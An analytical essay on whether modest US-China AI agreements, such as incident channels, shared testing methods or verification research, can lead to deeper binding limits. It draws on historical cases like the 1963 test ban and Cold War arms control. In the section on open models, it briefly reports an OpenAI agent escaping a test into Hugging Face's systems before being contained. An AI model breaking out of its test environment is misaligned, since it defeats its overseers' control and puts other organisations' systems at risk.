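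Some functionalists had expected governments to give up sovereignty bit by bit, like leaves pulled from an artichoke. Hoffmann replied that an artichoke has a heart, and that governments become more watchful as others get closer to it. He had a recent example from 1965, when the European Commission, the common market's executive, tried to strengthen its own powers, and President de Gaulle kept French ministers away from the common market's main meetings for about seven months.

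Later events supported Haas's theory more than Hoffmann expected, though not on defence. Eleven European countries adopted a common currency in 1999, which extended integration to a major area of policy. But each country still commands its own army, and EU foreign policy decisions still generally require unanimity. Haas declared his own theory obsolete but withdrew that judgment in his last book.

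Security rivalry can affect cooperation on AI earlier, because the same model can be both a commercial product and a military asset. A model that finds flaws in a bank's software so that engineers can fix them can find the same flaws for an attacker. Suppose two governments agree that companies must hold back such a model until banks and hospitals have repaired their systems. Each country's intelligence service would want to use the model during the delay and to know whether its rival was doing so, so a consumer-safety rule would become a matter of espionage. No measurement can distinguish a commercial model from a copy of it in a defence ministry, whereas nuclear inspectors can check uranium enrichment, which is below 5% for most power reactors and usually about 90% for weapons.

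In September 2026, Donald Trump divided AI issues much as Hoffmann would have predicted. He agreed with Xi Jinping to create an AI alert system but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The choice of coal and steel is a good reply to Hoffmann. Both had military as well as civilian uses, and in 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed pooling them partly to make another war between France and Germany materially impossible. The six governments began with these materials, and it worked. However, West Germany was a defeated country whose coal and steel were already under Allied controls, so it gained by exchanging those for controls that applied to France too. American troops also protected all six members. China would have no similar reason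 to accept joint control, and no stronger power protects both China and the United States.

### Promises that change little

Two governments that keep all their early AI agreements may still break a harder one. In the early 1990s, several scholars were optimistic that states would keep more demanding treaties in general. They had found that states keep most of their treaties with little threat of punishment, and they blamed most breaches on unclear terms, a lack of means or unexpected social and economic change. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted this finding but disputed the conclusion drawn from it. They compared the reasoning to judging school orchestras by counting wrong notes. An orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals may make no more mistakes than before, because it has switched to easier music.

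One measure of a treaty's depth is how far it makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done. Suppose that, without an agreement, a government would require companies to submit 18 of next year's 20 frontier models for testing. An agreement that requires 19 has a depth of one model. Full compliance is evidence that the government will test one more model than it had planned, but hardly evidence that it would test all 20 and block any that failed.

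States tend to sign treaties they expect to keep, which makes their compliance record look even better. Suppose keeping each of ten possible agreements would impose a burden on this government of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 units, while breaking any of them would bring a penalty of 3.5 units in retaliation and lost reputation. It would keep the three least burdensome agreements and break the other seven. Negotiators seldom spend years on a treaty they expect to fail, so the government signs only those three and has a perfect record. It would still break the agreement with a burden of 8 unless the penalty for breaking it were greater than 8. The government in this example hides nothing, so this problem is separate from that of opportunists who pass easy tests of trust.

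Downs and colleagues used a model of trade to show how quickly the need for penalties can grow. Two countries each charge tariffs of 100% unless they agree to cut them. If one cheats, it gains for one period, and then the other punishes it by raising tariffs for some time. Deeper cuts benefit both sides, but the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit. In their example, two periods of punishment are enough to support a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent punishment can't support a cut of more than about 37%.

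Cold War arms control fits this pattern fairly well. The interim agreement of 1972 froze land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those it had under construction. Its unratified successor of 1979 would have let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70%. The missile and conventional-force treaties at the end of the Cold War went much further, but Downs and colleagues doubt that they are a fair comparison, because the Soviet system that had built the weapons was disappearing. They contrast these agreements with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which was unusually ambitious and which its members repeatedly broke. One Japanese cruiser was 20% larger than announced, and two American aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over their limit.

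The usual reply is that agreements can also change behaviour. In *Compliance with International Agreements*, Simmons (1998) reviewed research that gave international law and institutions more weight than earlier scholars had. She later found that governments that had promised the International Monetary Fund not to restrict payments for trade were less likely to do so. But von Stein (2005) found that governments tended to make the promise when they were already prepared to keep it. Once she corrected for this, little of the effect remained.

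Oil tankers are a better example for those who expect small agreements to lead to larger ones. From 1954 to 1978, governments limited the amount of oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but ships released 3 to 30 times the legal amount. The governments then required separate ballast tanks, so that ships no longer had to carry water in tanks that had held oil. The new tanks were expensive and took up cargo space, but almost all owners complied. An inspector could see whether a ship had the tanks, and a port could detain a ship without a certificate. Detention cost the owner about $20,000 a day. Downs and colleagues rightly present this as a victory for enforcement, but it also shows that a weak agreement can lead to a deep one if negotiators find something easier to check and a penalty that governments are willing to use. An AI equivalent might bar an untested model from both countries'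 markets.

They were less fair to the Montreal Protocol, which they called shallow because companies had already made or planned most of the early cuts in CFCs. That may be true of the cuts agreed in 1987, but the later phase-out went much further.

Downs and colleagues conceded that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas had done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. A cheap, reliable way to measure another country's training runs would be such a change, but years of compliance with a shared glossary would leave the consequences of breaking a harder promise unchanged.

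### The 1963 test ban

An early agreement can also do harm by removing the pressure for a fuller one. The usual example is the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that they avoided the need for inspections on Soviet soil by leaving out underground tests. They reached agreement in twelve days.

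The three governments then tested about twice as many devices as before. The figures below come from Fedchenko's yearly counts in *Nuclear explosions, 1945–2017* and exclude the two bombs dropped on Japan.

| | Tests to the end of 1963 | Tests from 1964 on |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 347 | 683 |
| Soviet Union | 221 | 494 |
| Britain | 23 | 22 |
| Total | 591 | 1,199 |

All 1,199 later tests were underground. The later period was also longer, so the average rose only from about 32 tests a year to about 41, and no later year came near the 177 tests of 1962. The treaty required much more change from the Soviet Union than from the United States. In 1962 the United States was already conducting more than half of its tests underground, while the Soviet Union had only ever conducted two underground tests.

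Public pressure faded at about the same time. Radioactive fallout had frightened people because it reached them directly, and it had begun to appear in wheat and milk. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) reports that 64% of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem in 1959, but only 16% did by 1965. The Student Peace Union, which had drawn hundreds of delegates to its national conventions, attracted 25 in the spring of 1964 and disbanded.

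Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* attributes the decline partly to the treaty and better relations with Moscow, which persuaded many people that the danger had passed, and partly to the Vietnam War, which drew activists away. The war doesn't explain the Student Peace Union's collapse very well, since the first large American combat units arrived in Vietnam a year later. The peaceful end of the Cuban Missile Crisis might explain part of it. Whatever the cause, politicians who wanted to keep testing faced much less opposition after 1963.

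The Limited Test Ban Treaty's preamble promised further talks on ending all tests but set no date. The treaty also let each of its three original parties veto amendments. In 1988 other members proposed extending the ban to underground tests, which the United States strongly opposed, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (LTBT)*. A comprehensive ban opened for signature only in September 1996, after all three original parties had stopped testing. It is still not in force, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* nonetheless credits it with a strong norm against testing.

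Even so, the partial treaty probably did more good than harm. Afterwards, governments put far less radioactive material into the air. A survey of baby teeth cited by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation had found a marked rise in strontium-90 in children born after large-scale testing began. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks the treaty did little to limit the superpowers' arms race but slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive. The Center also says the treaty laid the groundwork for the comprehensive ban, but that is harder to believe because the ban came 33 years later.

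Critics of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty need to show that a comprehensive ban was achievable. That summer it probably wasn't, given the dispute over inspections. They have a better case about the following years, when the public, had it still been worried about testing, might have pushed governments to resume negotiations. Similarly, if an AI agreement covered harms that voters notice, such as faked videos of political leaders, but not the training of more dangerous models, voters might reasonably conclude that their governments had the problem under control and stop pressing for more.

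### The cheapest thing to cancel

China cancelled three sets of military talks with the United States on 5 August 2022, three days after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, arrived in Taiwan. China also suspended talks on climate change and cooperation on drugs, crime, legal assistance and illegal migration. Only the military talks had anything to do with Taiwan, and they were meant to prevent the kind of crisis that a dispute over Taiwan might cause. In July 2024 China suspended talks on arms control and non-proliferation because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The two governments had held only one round of these talks, the previous November.

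Linkage, which means making cooperation on one issue depend on what happens on another, particularly threatens low-stakes agreements. Suppose Beijing wants to protest and can either cancel a dialogue, losing 1 unit of benefit, or restrict trade, losing 10. It will cancel the dialogue unless it needs to do serious damage. Low stakes make an agreement safe to enter, but a rival that also loses little by leaving has little reason to stay. Governments other than China's use linkage too. Washington broke off nuclear stability talks with Moscow after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

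On 26 August 2022, three weeks after the suspensions, Beijing still signed an agreement that let American inspectors examine the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York. China had resisted such inspections for years, but without them about 200 companies faced removal from American stock exchanges. The agreement survived the Taiwan crisis because cancelling it would have been expensive for China. An incident channel could have some of the same protection if each government believed the channel might bring it a warning it badly needed.

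Suspended talks can also resume. Joe Biden and Xi agreed to resume climate talks in November 2022 and military talks a year later. Their statement on human control of nuclear weapons came in November 2024, only four months after China had suspended the arms-control talks. But the interruptions came when relations were worst and governments most needed to talk. Interruptions also make it hard to build expertise, since officials may change jobs before the next meeting.

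Governments can use linkage to seek concessions as well as to protest. China wants the advanced chips that American export controls restrict, so some Americans fear that Beijing will offer safety talks in return for looser controls. That exchange would favor China, which could cancel the talks a week after the chips arrived, while the United States could not take the chips back. China could then use them to train the models that the talks were about. American officials might also ease controls without being asked, to preserve a dialogue they had publicly praised. Chinese officials, in contrast, worry that Washington will use safety as a reason to keep the controls.

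Trade and AI are difficult to keep apart. In *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit*, Mueller (2026) reported that the two sides discussed both in the same talks that September. A few days earlier, Curi and Caputo (2026) had reported in *Scoop* that Washington was open to discussing the risks both countries face from AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose job gives him reason to think about trade, spoke for the American side on both occasions.

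Linkage can still be useful. Downs and colleagues list it among the ways to enforce a treaty, and mention the United States and the Soviet Union in the Kissinger years. For example, Washington could license chips in small batches and stop if China broke a safety agreement. This would give China something to lose, much as Schelling's divided payments did for his two donors. But each batch would also strengthen China's AI industry, so the arrangement makes sense only if the agreement is worth more than the advantage the United States gives up, which is unlikely if the agreement only provides for a few meetings a year.

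### Telling carry-over from ritual

Governments can hold talks for years and issue a longer communiqué each time without getting any closer to a binding limit. Outsiders could observe several things that would help show whether talks are making progress toward one.

| What to look at | Carry-over | Ritual |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | A developer postpones a release or admits a tester it had refused | Governments promise what their companies already do |
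| Bad news | A government reports its own failure before the other side discovers it | Officials exchange test messages and published research |
| Penalties | A stricter rule comes with faster checks and a higher cost for breaking it | The list of promises grows and the penalties stay the same |
| Security | Defence officials join, or an exemption for military systems shrinks | The agenda stays civilian year after year |
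| Quarrels | Officials meet on schedule after an arms sale to Taiwan | Talks stop in every dispute and restart when relations improve |

Changed behaviour is the best evidence that an agreement is working, but outsiders can misread it. A developer might postpone a release because its model performs badly, then let its government credit the agreement. Attendance at meetings is easier to observe but is weaker evidence, since two governments may keep meeting because the meetings commit them to nothing. A government's report of an embarrassing failure is harder to dismiss, because a rival could use it against that government.

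Measuring an agreement's depth requires a record, made before it takes effect, of what each side would have done anyway. In November 2026, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before their release, The Straits Times reported. Researchers could list the tests that each leading American and Chinese developer already runs or has announced, then check a year later for new ones. They could do the same for developers in countries outside the exchange. If those developers had added the same tests, the exchange probably caused little of the change.

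## Which AI issues suit a first step

Officials and scholars have proposed several first steps, including an exchange of testing methods, which Bessent expects the United States and China to hold. The table compares seven of these steps on the five factors that lower the stakes, and lists what each would produce that a harder agreement could use. The ratings are rough judgements, and a narrower version of almost any topic would score better.

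| Candidate | Loss if the rival cheats | Effect on relative power | Ease of checking | Ease of getting out | Domestic controversy | What it leaves for a harder agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Very small | Almost none | Very hard | Easy | Low | A principle |
| Shared risk-management practice | Very small | Very small | Easy on paper, hard inside companies | Easy | Low | Definitions and thresholds |
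| Warning of AI incidents | Small | Small | Easy to test the line, hard to spot a missing warning | Easy | Low to moderate | A reporting channel and a scale of severity |
| Exchanging testing methods | Small, except for weapons-related tests | Small, except for weapons-related tests | Moderate | Hard, since nobody can take back a method | Moderate | Tests that both sides trust |
| Keeping dangerous capabilities from non-state actors | Moderate | Large if it restricts open models | Moderate | Easy to leave, but nobody can recall a published model | Moderate to high | An agreed list of dangerous capabilities |
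| Research on verification | Small at first, large if a hidden flaw survives into a treaty | Small | Moderate | Hard, since nobody can take back what engineers learn | High | The means to check limits on training |
| Rules for military AI | Large | Possibly large | Very hard | Easy | High | Practice in dealing with defence ministries |

The issues that carry the least risk tend to produce the least that later agreements can use. Joint research on verification would produce the most, but it would bring a rival's engineers close to data centres and chips.

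### Safe topics with little in them

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) point out in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that Biden and Xi negotiated only the timing and setting of their 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. Neither government made its policy depend on the other's.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing suggests that other nuclear powers could join the statement and that China and the United States could turn its principle into detailed rules, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an overview of Chinese commentary from May 2026. Sun thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, so the two governments would have to set firm limits on its use there.

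Using AI for missile warning is not a low-stakes issue. Software might analyze satellite images and alert a president that missiles are probably on the way. The president would still decide how to respond, but with only a few minutes and little other information. To agree on whether to allow such software, each government would have to reveal something about how its own warning system works.

Shared risk-management practice means agreeing on how a developer should look for dangers, judge them and respond. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared 30 Chinese and 14 American government and company documents in their original languages. They found the strongest agreement on telling users about a system, making it reliable, consulting outsiders and using AI to improve safety. Agreement was weak on risk assessments,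 disclosing information and controlling inputs such as computing power. Some of these are matters that a harder agreement would need most. A cap on training, for example, would be a control on computing power, and governments could hardly check it unless developers disclosed what they were doing.

The same word can also refer to different policies. The United States and China both had some form of registration, but the American rule covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, while the Chinese rule covered services that could sway or mobilise the public.

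The researchers collected these documents in April 2024, and much of the American material came from an executive order that Trump has since rescinded. The two countries have moved closer, at least on thresholds. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (Geneva Centre for Security Policy, 2026) reports that China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has a separate tier for advanced systems near 10²⁶ operations. A bipartisan draft law in the US Congress proposes a similar threshold. Writing down a common figure would therefore require very little change from either government.

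### Warning of incidents

A line for reporting AI incidents would produce more lasting results at about the same risk. Elmgren and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, count it among the cheapest instruments either government has. They propose using it when an AI system's malfunction, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. A gradual decline in a model's performance would not count. Messages would be voluntary and contain only technical facts.

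They also suggest that the State Department could run the American side of the line with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main contact with frontier developers. On the Chinese side, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI and oversees security assessments before release. The Cyberspace Administration has technical staff and is close to the country's leaders, so it might pass a warning to engineers without first sending it to senior political officials. China's 2025 emergency plan already lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

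In both China and the United States, the people who understand frontier models best often have no authority to act. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that no single American institution is clearly responsible for model evaluation, release decisions or talks with other governments about AI risk. A duty officer in Beijing could therefore reach the right contact in Washington and still have to wait while several agencies worked out which of them should handle the matter.

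Elmgren and Koh would exclude clearly hostile incidents that one government attributes to another. This rule would avoid some arguments, but officials often can't apply it in time. Xiao (2026) warns in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that a government may have only a short time to tell a technical failure from an attack, and may retaliate for an accident. The rule would be most useful when engineers first find a foreign AI agent inside a power company's network, but at that point they don't know whether anyone sent it.

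It would be better to define an incident by what happened than by what anyone intended. In 2015, China and the United States promised not to steal trade secrets by hacking "with the intent" of helping their own companies. The promise soon failed, and Kimmel observes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that neither side trusted the other to judge intent. By contrast, engineers can check whether an AI system has entered another country's network without permission.

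Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing body that would define types of incident, exchange information routinely, set procedures for warnings and review incidents afterwards. A stricter agreement could reuse the definitions and reviews. They model the body on the 1998 maritime agreement between the US and Chinese defence ministries. If it copied that agreement's veto over agenda items, it would probably never review the worst incidents.

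Company reports could supply the line with information. GCSP suggests that developers report a critical incident within about 72 hours, roughly as New York's law requires. That is fast enough to learn from a failure but much too slow to stop a runaway agent.

### When safety help makes a rival stronger

Explaining how to make AI safer is riskier than warning of an accident, because a safer system is often more useful. American officials faced a similar problem with permissive action links, the nuclear locks that Imbrie and Kania took as their model. In the early 1960s, the United States shared basic designs with the Soviet Union because a rogue Soviet launch would have endangered Americans too. The first locks were also simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets, as *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* notes.

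The United States later declined to give similar help to China and Pakistan. In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), which examines such decisions, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a common interest in preventing accidents isn't enough when the technology is complex, because passing it on takes detailed exchanges between specialists who already trust one another. By the time of these refusals, engineers had begun to build locks deep into the warhead, so it was hard to discuss the locks without discussing the warhead.

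Hecker (2026) recounts in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that China and the United States had cooperated on nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety after their political opening in the early 1970s. General scientific contact was evidently not enough. If the pattern holds for AI, years of seminars on ethics may do little to prepare engineers to discuss how to control a frontier model.

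American officials also feared that if Pakistan had better locks on its weapons, it would feel able to keep them closer to readiness, which could increase the overall danger. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) describes a similar danger with AI, using the seatbelt comparison that others have applied to hotlines. If China's military trusted its AI more, it might use that AI in systems where a rare failure could start a war.

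RAND describes three ways safety work can directly improve a rival's capabilities. Some methods serve both purposes from the start. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly, can align a model with freedom or Communist Party ideology equally well. Other work is easy to repurpose, as when a developer uses a test of hacking ability to train a model to hack better. And research into what happens inside a model, done mainly to check that it is safe, has occasionally led to more efficient designs. Such designs would especially help Chinese companies that can't buy enough advanced chips.

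Sheehan (2026) writes in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that if a technique made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, the United States would probably want even its adversaries to use it. The figures are hypothetical, and nobody can yet measure gains in safety or capability that precisely.

The 2% may also matter less than what the rival does with the safer model. Suppose a rival runs 400 AI systems in sensitive jobs, each with a 1% chance of a serious failure in a year, so four failures are expected. A technique that cuts the chance by a quarter lowers the expected number to three. But if the rival then runs a third more systems, about 533, the number returns to four. If it also moves some of them from offices to air defence, the total harm could be greater than before.

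How much a military would expand its use of AI if it became more reliable depends on how much unreliability holds that military back now. Imbrie and Kania noted that this varies between countries but left the question for later research, and it is probably the most important unknown in the argument.

One argument for sharing anyway is that Chinese researchers would discover most of these methods themselves. RAND accepts this but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter if progress speeds up. That argument has weakened since RAND made it in January 2025. In September 2026, Xiao described Silicon Valley's shock at how close one Chinese model, Kimi K3, had come to the American frontier. Sheehan also expects that some future safety breakthroughs may come from China.

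RAND proposes starting with nontechnical subjects, such as risk frameworks, red lines and the experience of running a safety institute. The United States might learn more than it gave away, since all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting, which American officials were still discussing. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who proposes a similar start with official channels, nonbinding guidelines and limited sharing of information about incidents.

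Avoiding technical detail is a sensible way to prevent leaks, but it is hard to reconcile with RAND's own lesson from the nuclear locks that earlier contact between experts made later help possible. Talks on risk frameworks mostly bring together people who write policy. If Ding is right, complex technical help depends on trust between the people who build the systems, and they may never meet if the programme avoids technical detail.

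### Four kinds of joint research

A more systematic way to choose a first step is to ask which research would be least dangerous to do with a rival. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and 20 colleagues, considers four risks. Joint work might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, or help the rival more than its partner. It might also expose secrets about other technology, such as the weak points of a power grid, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

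Bucknall and colleagues rated four areas of research against these risks.

| Area | Advances capabilities everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
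| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols are written procedures, such as company safety frameworks, definitions of an incident or standards for guarding a model's weights (the numbers needed to copy it). They scored best because they record what both sides already know, and negotiators can leave out anything secret. The main danger is that governments and companies may bend standards to favour their own industries.

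Verification checks a claim somebody has already made, such as how much computing power a training run used, while evaluation looks for things nobody has declared, such as whether a model can help design a virus. A verifier can therefore learn less than an evaluator, provided the two sides agree beforehand on what it may measure. The Open Skies Treaty followed this principle by letting states fly over one another's territory only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

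Working together on verification still carries some security risk. Inspectors who come to count chips may notice how a data centre is guarded, and engineers need to know a chip's design to build a monitor that goes inside it. A monitor that works independently of the chip's design would reveal less. A rival might also plant a flaw in a jointly built tool and use it years later to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues recommend developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

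Evaluations scored worse because testers have to draw out a model's full abilities to learn how much harm it could do, and the methods for doing so can also improve the model. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" raised its scores on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. Tests for false or biased answers reveal much less of value to a rival than tests for biological or hacking skills.

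Infrastructure includes shared computers and research software. A computing cluster for safety research could also train a dangerous model, although partners would be more likely to notice this on a shared machine. Software that only runs tests, such as Inspect from Britain's AI Security Institute, carries much less risk.

The reasons behind the ranking are more useful than the grades. Verification beat evaluations by only half a grade on three of the four risks and tied on the other. Bucknall and colleagues describe no scoring procedure, so another group could easily have reversed the order. They also leave the benefits of cooperation to later research, and they mostly rate each area on the assumption that partners would avoid its sensitive parts. None of the 22 listed a Chinese institution, and a Chinese panel might worry more about foreigners learning which chips Chinese companies use.

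If both sides contribute only what the other already knows, neither learns a new technique, which helps explain why the safest area of cooperation offers so little. They can still gain by replacing two definitions with one, much as drivers gain from agreeing on a side of the road. But neither government can learn from a common definition of a large training run whether the other is conducting one.

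Verification research could be a suitable first step. A joint trial of a meter would be safest on old chips. But even if both governments came to trust the meter on a five-year-old chip, they would still have to test it on the chips that train frontier models, which they guard most closely.

### Rules for military AI

Military rules are a poor first step in almost every respect. Suppose two navies promise that a person will approve every shot by an armed drone. If one secretly drops the rule, its drones may fire first in every encounter, and the other navy may find out only in battle. Military rules do have the advantage that they would involve the ministries that a harder agreement would have to cover, which is partly why Aguirre wanted to begin with them.

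Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*, written after Biden and Xi met in November 2023, calls military uses arguably the hardest subject for the two governments. It suggests the smaller step of forming common expectations about how rigorously to test AI systems before fielding them. This could fit into the reviews of new weapons that the law of war requires and many militaries already conduct. Officers could compare review methods without disclosing how a particular weapon performed in tests. But better testing also produces better weapons, so the seatbelt problem is at its worst here.

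### What Chinese and American experts would put first

Kimmel, a former American diplomat, asked two small groups to rate twelve topics for a government dialogue. One group was seven former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China, and the other was six people involved in unofficial dialogues on AI safety. Both groups thought cooperation was valuable, but the former officials gave only nuclear risk and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software a better than even chance of progress. The safety group was more hopeful about nearly every topic.

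When Kimmel combined feasibility with value, the leading topics were AI's contribution to chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons, biosecurity controls on models, non-state actors and nuclear risk. This ranking isn't reliable, because it came from thirteen people found through Kimmel's own contacts and referrals, and none of the former officials was Chinese. Companies and governments make it harder to cooperate on repairing software by restricting access to some of the models that could do the repairs. Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Claude Mythos, its model with exceptional hacking ability, and in July 2026 the US government was still restricting the newer Mythos 5 to approved American users.

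Xiao, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, also considers misuse by non-state actors the most promising subject. But she thinks the least sensitive subjects are AI's effects on children, jobs and education, where the two governments could most easily show goodwill. Sun adds climate change and public health. MacCarthy and Schonander's short list instead covers hacking, weapons of mass destruction and failures that could wreck critical infrastructure.

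The American list is better preparation for a harder agreement. China has strict rules for companion chatbots, and American officials might learn from them how to protect children, but not how to verify a training run. Cooperation on child safety also would not reveal much about a government's intentions, since a hostile government wants to protect its children too.

Chinese experts also care about who writes the rules. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai wants to exchange incident reports, testing methods and ways to detect deepfakes, but says China would not accept "being folded passively into" frameworks that the United States had defined alone. This matters most for testing, because the two countries have tested for different things. Siddiqui and colleagues found that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank, had listed hazardous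 chemicals as forbidden content, in the same broad category as gambling and pornography. American evaluators asked whether a model made a weapon easier to build than the internet alone did.

A model that recites a recipe available in any library might fail the Chinese test and pass the American one. A model that helps a chemist fix a failed reaction, without mentioning anything forbidden, might do the reverse. The gap between the two approaches has since narrowed. GCSP reports that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI have published a framework that requires tests for extreme risks before release. A joint test would still need to check both whether a model produces forbidden content and whether it gives practical help in causing harm.

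The wide agreement on non-state actors does not extend to open models. Both governments want to stop criminals from stealing model weights, but a developer that publishes its weights gives them to everyone, and almost all leading Chinese models are open in this way. MacCarthy and Schonander advise Washington not to press China on open models, because Beijing would see this as an attempt to hold back its industry and because American policy encourages open models too. Cai objects to treating open-source models as a security threat. Defenders also benefit from open models. Xiao writes that a Chinese one helped to contain an OpenAI agent that had escaped from a test into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

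A first agreement could cover the theft of model weights but not their publication. Both governments could sign it easily, but it would not stop terrorists from using models that anyone can download, and this gap will grow as open models improve. The governments could go slightly further by agreeing on tests that every developer should run before publishing weights. The agreement would not have to say which results should stop publication, so it would restrict nobody at first, but it would give both governments the same evidence about what a model can do while the model can still be withheld.

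## What the United States and China have done, 2023 to 2026

Most of these first steps are still proposals. In three years of official contact on AI, the United States and China have agreed on one principle about nuclear weapons, started talks twice and promised an incident channel. This limited record is the only direct evidence on whether early AI cooperation between the two governments makes later cooperation easier. If it does, what they did in 2023 and 2024 should have contributed to what they did in 2026.

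### Biden and Xi

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, near San Francisco, on 15 November 2023. The White House said they had affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI "through U.S.-China government talks", and China also listed talks on AI among the results. They announced no pledge to keep AI out of nuclear command and autonomous weapons, although press reports before the meeting had suggested they would. AI was a minor item at the meeting. According to a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2023), the White House's biggest successes were a Chinese commitment to curb the trade in fentanyl ingredients and the return of the military talks that Beijing had cancelled in 2022.

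The AI talks in Geneva took six months to arrange and lasted one day, 14 May 2024. Two technology officials, Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department, led the American delegation. Yang Tao, who ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. He brought officials from the science and industry ministries and the internet regulator, but his own job was managing relations with the United States, including China's grievances.

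After the Geneva talks, the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The two governments issued no joint statement and set no date for a second round, which never took place. The talks also did little to build a network of experts, because Chhabra and Center had no obvious Chinese counterpart to call afterward.

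When Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both the Chinese and American official summaries included this point. The White House said the leaders' understandings on AI built on the Geneva dialogue and on two United Nations resolutions, one from each country and co-sponsored by the other. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* also credits the Geneva dialogue with the nuclear statement. The dialogue may have helped prepare the statement, but the United States had already adopted the principle on its own in its 2022 nuclear review.

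The Lima statement created no working group and no schedule. Two months later Donald Trump took office, and by April 2025 the two countries were in a trade war. Xi named AI as a promising area for cooperation when he met Trump in Busan, South Korea, that October, but officials held no formal talks on AI risk for two years after Geneva.

### From Beijing to Washington

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called planned talks on "AI protocols" one of the visit's three most important achievements and said they would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. China's foreign ministry confirmed only on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to a dialogue between governments on AI, and it did not specify the topics (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures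 Historic Deals with China* (2026), presented the visit as a success for American workers, farmers and industry. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, from Stanford's DigiChina project, specialists considered the promise of the new channels uncertain.

Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they took eighteen to begin. On 20 September, in Manhattan, he proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that chip export controls were not discussed and that Beijing did not immediately accept the proposal.

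Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the AI discussion during the eighth round of their trade negotiations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry briefing carried in Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. The ministry called it the first dialogue on AI under the trade mechanism and said follow-up would go through the same mechanism (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). The delegations were better matched than in Geneva because each leader was a senior economic official with access to his president, but neither ran an agency that tests AI models or commands troops.

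Xi arrived in Washington on a state visit three days later. According to China's account of the talks, he told Trump that the two countries could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse of the technology (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). At the end of the visit, each government published its own version of what they had agreed, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

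| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence" (SI) | "AI" |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree on establishing it |
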